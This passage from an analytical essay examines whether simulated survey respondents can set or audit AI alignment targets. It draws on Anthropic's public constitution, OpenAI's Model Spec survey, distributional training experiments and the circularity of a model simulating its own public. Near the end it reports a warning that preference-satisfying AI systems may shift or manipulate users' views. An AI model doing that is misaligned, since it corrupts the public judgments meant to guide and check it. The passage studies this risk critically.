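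Molly Crockett and Lisa Messeri are more concerned about false confidence. In *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, they warn that researchers who hope to study more diverse populations with simulated participants may develop "illusions of generalizability", believing that their findings apply more widely than they do. In an interview with Scientific American, they described the broader risk of AI in science as "producing more while understanding less". In alignment, a report on 1,000 simulated people in each of 100 countries could look like a global consultation even though nobody in those countries had answered a question.

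A published reply, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, accepts this criticism of models that replace participants but defends models as tools that make research with diverse people easier. PPI is closer to the second use because people still have to answer every question. However, participants have no say over which questions the developer asks or how their answers are used. Agnew et al. would let participants help set the agenda and supervise the models that stand in for them. A developer who has already recruited a sample could at least show participants how the model answered for people like them and let them object.

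### Replies and three uses

Defenders of distributional targets can reply that always giving the same answer to a contested question also favors one view, which a small group of employees or paid raters may have chosen. Wu and Bodhwani argue that finding one broadly acceptable answer is different from representing how many people hold each view.

A developer could partly answer the objection about reflection by estimating the views people hold after they have read and discussed arguments. It would collect these views from a small sample of people and use them to correct a simulated deliberation. Because deliberation takes hours, each human answer would cost far more than in an ordinary survey, and simulated answers save the most money when human ones are expensive. But the gain in precision depends on predicting which individuals will change their minds, and nobody has shown that a model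 can do this.

Zhi-Xuan et al. also concede that, since people can't negotiate every detail, AI could be aligned with norms they would hypothetically agree to. This weakens the objection about consent, because simulation could in principle estimate those norms. Simulation would not satisfy Agnew et al., for whom taking part matters in itself, and a developer would still need real negotiations to check the simulated ones.

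Because some common views are wrong, a developer can first set limits on which answers are acceptable and use the distribution only to choose among those. This is sensible, but the limits have to come from something other than the survey.

How much the objections matter depends on what the developer does with the distribution:

- In an audit, the distribution is only a standard of comparison. An auditor who finds that a model gives an answer 1% of the time when 41% of people give it has learned something useful, even if the model shouldn't match the 41%. The objections have the least force here.
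- In training to match, the distribution determines what the model does. All three objections apply fully, because the developer treats stated opinions as the goal, common errors included, and users have to live with the result.
- In writing rules, the distribution is one piece of evidence, and people can reject a popular proposal for good reasons. Consent matters most if the developer claims that the public chose the rules. A simulated public can't support that claim.

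A model can also report a distribution without imitating it. If a user asks what Americans think about abortion, an accurate answer gives the percentages. Reporting needs good estimates but raises few of the ethical problems.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Two AI companies have asked people directly how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had members of the public write a constitution, meaning a list of principles for training a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

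The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region and had some familiarity with generative AI. On the online platform Polis, participants voted on one another's statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals they couldn't put into practice, which left 275 statements.

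The researchers chose statements that had support in both of two opinion groups, which the software formed from participants' voting patterns. Each statement's score was the product of the shares agreeing in the two groups. Suppose the groups contain 65% and 35% of participants, and that 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Overall, 79% agree, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.50, or about 0.48. The cut-off was 0.723, so at least 72% of each group had to agree. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The cut-off was much stricter than a simple majority, but a view held by only a quarter of participants did indeed have no chance of becoming a principle.

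About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models were about equally good at maths and language tasks, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test.

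On OpinionQA, the set of Pew questions from the first section, the model trained on the public's principles was 2 to 3 points less representative of US opinion than the other model, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of the public's principles about impartiality. If so, people's political opinions are a poor guide to what they want a chatbot to say about politics. Matching those opinions, as distributional pluralism would require, would have gone against the principles the public chose.

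### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal response is debatable. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices. About a third lived in the US, and all had to be able to read English.

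OpenAI compared these rankings with GPT-5 Thinking's rankings of the same responses according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which two participants agree with each other, because no single ranking can match everyone's when people disagree.

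Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the changes clarified the rules on political content for broad audiences, but OpenAI rejected a preference for allowing tailored political content for reasons that the rankings couldn't reveal, such as the risk of large-scale targeted persuasion. This fits the view that preferences are evidence rather than the alignment target, but it also means that OpenAI made the final decision.

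OpenAI acknowledges that participants ranked the responses to each prompt without weighing trade-offs between principles, that it didn't check its final proposals with them, and that a process with many automated parts may lack legitimacy. In a follow-up, participants rated possible features of a response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own features. These ratings give some of the reasons behind a ranking, so they are closer to principles than a choice among four responses is.

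Both companies looked for views that most participants shared, rather than using their surveys as distributions. OpenAI left disagreement among participants for future research.

### What simulation would have added

In Anthropic's case, simulated answers could have filled in missing votes. The participants cast at most 14% of the votes they could have cast on the 275 statements, or about 139 per statement. That makes the scores quite uncertain, so chance decided whether some statements became principles. For example, if 85% of each group agreed with a statement, its true score would be 0.72, almost exactly at the cut-off. With 139 votes split 65% to 35% between the groups, the measured score would have a standard error of about 0.054, so it could easily be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.83.

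If simulated votes correlated at 0.3 with real ones, using them to correct for who happened to vote on each statement would reduce the standard error to about 0.052. Asking participants for 100 votes each instead of 38 would reduce it to 0.033. The simulation would use each person's votes on other statements, which might raise the correlation, but an ordinary statistical model could use those votes too.

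Simulation might have been more useful before the survey. Hullman and colleagues describe simulating a study to find problems with its design before running it with people. In Anthropic's pilots, participants who weren't given example statements were confused and made irrelevant proposals. OpenAI had to choose which prompts to show, and a simulation might have indicated which ones were likely to divide people. Errors in such simulations waste some effort but don't enter the final result.

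PPI corrects averages, and no similar formula exists for correcting a list of principles that simulated people might have proposed. A language model can easily write a thousand statements about chatbots, and some might be better than the public's. Without asking people, though, nobody would know whether the public cared about accessibility or the idea appeared only in the model's output.

### Training a small model on Pew's distributions

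A model trained to match a survey will have errors from training as well as from the survey. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) measured how closely Llama 3.2, in a very small version with 1 billion parameters, could match the distributions in OpinionQA. Jo trained it on 70% of about 1,500 questions, used 15% to choose the best version, and tested that version on the remaining 15%.

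The measure was the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of answers that would have to move for two distributions to match, multiplied by how far they would have to go along the scale. For example, one question asks what priority the government should give to education spending, with four options from "a top priority" to "should not be done". Moving 10% of answers to the next option gives a distance of 0.1 steps, and moving them from the first option to the last gives 0.3. The total variation distance from the earlier section on distributions is 10% in both cases, so figures on the two measures aren't comparable.

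| Model | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.22 |
| Same adjustment of confidence for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best adjustment for each question, using its true answers | 0.11 |
| After training, on training questions | 0.12 |
| After training, on unseen questions | 0.13 |

Training removed about 40% of the distance on questions that the model hadn't seen. This was almost as good as adjusting the model's confidence separately for every question, which requires already knowing the answers. Most of the remaining error wasn't due to the questions being new, because the model did only slightly better on its training questions and didn't closely match those distributions either.

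Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others. Training nearly always helped, and it helped most when the topics were related, such as when the model was trained on politics and tested on trust in institutions. This is encouraging for developers who can't survey every subject, although all the questions came from the same organisation and the same country.

Training had mixed side effects. The trained model did worse on almost all the topics shown from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, perhaps because training on answer letters interfered with choosing them on other tasks. Another version, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, did better on MMLU but cut off about a third of its short stories and wrote jokes without punchlines. Such training may harm larger models less.

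More important for alignment, Jo saw no clear change in the model's free-form answers after it was trained on Pew's questions. The test used 100 responses to each of eight prompts, including one about the death penalty and one about universal healthcare. Users mostly ask chatbots for text rather than a choice among options, so a model could score much better in a multiple-choice audit while giving users the same answers as before.

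Auditing the text itself requires measuring the values in it, and language models don't do that reliably either. In *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026), several models rated how strongly texts supported or opposed a value, from −10 to 10. Ratings switched between support and opposition from model to model 48% of the time. Having the models compare texts with one another reduced this to 29%, which is still high for a measuring instrument.

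### How exact a target must be

Jo's results make it possible to ask whether a developer should worry more about errors in the survey or errors in training. The comparison has to use the same distance for both. Jo numbers the options 1, 2, 3 and so on but doesn't specify whether the distances are in steps or rescaled so that the whole scale has a length of 1. The table therefore gives the average sampling error both ways, for a question with four equally popular answers:

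| Human sample | Distance, whole scale = 1 | Distance in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 0.036 | 0.11 |
| 100 people plus a 10% gain from simulation | 0.035 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 people | 0.012 | 0.035 |

If Jo's 0.13 is on the rescaled measure, the training error is more than three times the sampling error with 100 people. If it is in steps, the two errors are about equal with 100 people, and the training error is almost four times the sampling error with 1,000. Either way, the extra precision from simulated answers is negligible compared with the training error. A larger model with better training might reduce that error enough to reverse the comparison.

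Bias in the human sample can matter more than random sampling error. For a yes-or-no question, the rescaled Wasserstein distance is the difference between the two shares of yes answers. Pew's opt-in samples were off by an average of 11.2 percentage points for adults under 30. That is a distance of 0.11, which is close to Jo's training error. Improving the human sample would therefore be worthwhile even for a developer whose training is no more accurate than Jo's.

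An audit needs less precision if the auditor is looking for large gaps. The table shows how many randomly chosen people an auditor needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap between a model and a population that is evenly divided on a question:

| Real gap (points) | Human answers alone | With a 3% gain from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 48 |
| 10 | 196 | 190 |
| 5 | 784 | 761 |

Durmus and colleagues found a 40-point gap between their model and Americans, which would have been obvious in a sample of a few dozen people. Detecting a 5-point gap requires a large sample for every question, and it isn't clear that gaps this small matter. No user can tell whether a model gives an answer 50% or 55% of the time, though over a million conversations the difference is 50,000 answers.

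For written rules, the estimate only has to be on the right side of a threshold. Suppose a developer adopts any rule that more than half of the population supports. If true support is 60%, a random sample of 100 people would lead to the wrong decision about 2% of the time. If true support is 53%, the error rate is 27% with 100 people and 3% with 1,000. When support is that close to the threshold, asking more people or looking for a compromise would usually be better than refining the estimate with simulated answers.

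### When the model simulates its own public

A developer may well simulate the public with the same model it is trying to align. This is circular, because the model's views can influence the simulated answers that are supposed to correct those views. Safety training can also influence these answers, which is probably why Westwood's survey-taking agent never endorsed two items about a desire for chaos.

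Suppose 47% of people consider something wrong, and that the simulated share is always 5 points too high plus half the model's own error. The model itself gives the answer "wrong" 67% of the time, so its error is 20 points and the simulated share is 47 + 5 + 10 = 62%. The developer trains the model to match this figure, simulates the public again with the new version, and repeats the process:

| Training rounds | Model's own answer (%) | Simulated public (%) | Apparent gap (points) | Real gap (points) |
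|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 62 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 | 62 | 59.5 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 2 | 59.5 | 58.25 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| Many | 57 | 57 | 0 | 10 |

The process improves the model, but it stops once the model matches its own simulation. An audit against the simulated public would then find no gap, although the model is still 10 points off. That is twice the error the simulation would have had without any influence from the model's own views.

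A random human sample prevents this circularity for the questions that people answer. PPI cancels the model's bias whatever its source, so the model's views can't shift the estimate on average. With 1,000 people, the target would usually be within about 3 points of 47% in every round. The developer has to keep the individual human answers out of training or recruit new people for the next round, because PPI is valid only if nobody has fitted the model to the sample.

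Simulating respondents with a different company's model would also reduce the circularity but might not eliminate it, because two models can share an error, as Google's and LG's did in the Korean study.

Models still influence other parts of the process when the answers come from people. In OpenAI's survey, people ranked responses written entirely by models, and a model interpreted the Model Spec. OpenAI notes that this model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected its interpretation. So the 80% agreement may partly reflect what the model had learned about people's preferences rather than the content of the Model Spec. A simple test would be to give the model a very different set of rules and see how far the agreement falls.

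A human sample also cannot correct for a model's influence on the people in it. If millions of people discuss moral questions with a chatbot, some will adopt its views, and a later survey will accurately record the change. The model will then seem better aligned, although only the public's views have changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that systems built to satisfy current preferences may shift or manipulate them, and that it is hard to say which changes are legitimate. Developers could compare frequent users with similar people who rarely use chatbots or, better, give a random group access and follow it alongside a control group over time. Such a study could measure how much the chatbot changed people's views, but the developer would still have to decide whether the earlier or the later views should be the target.
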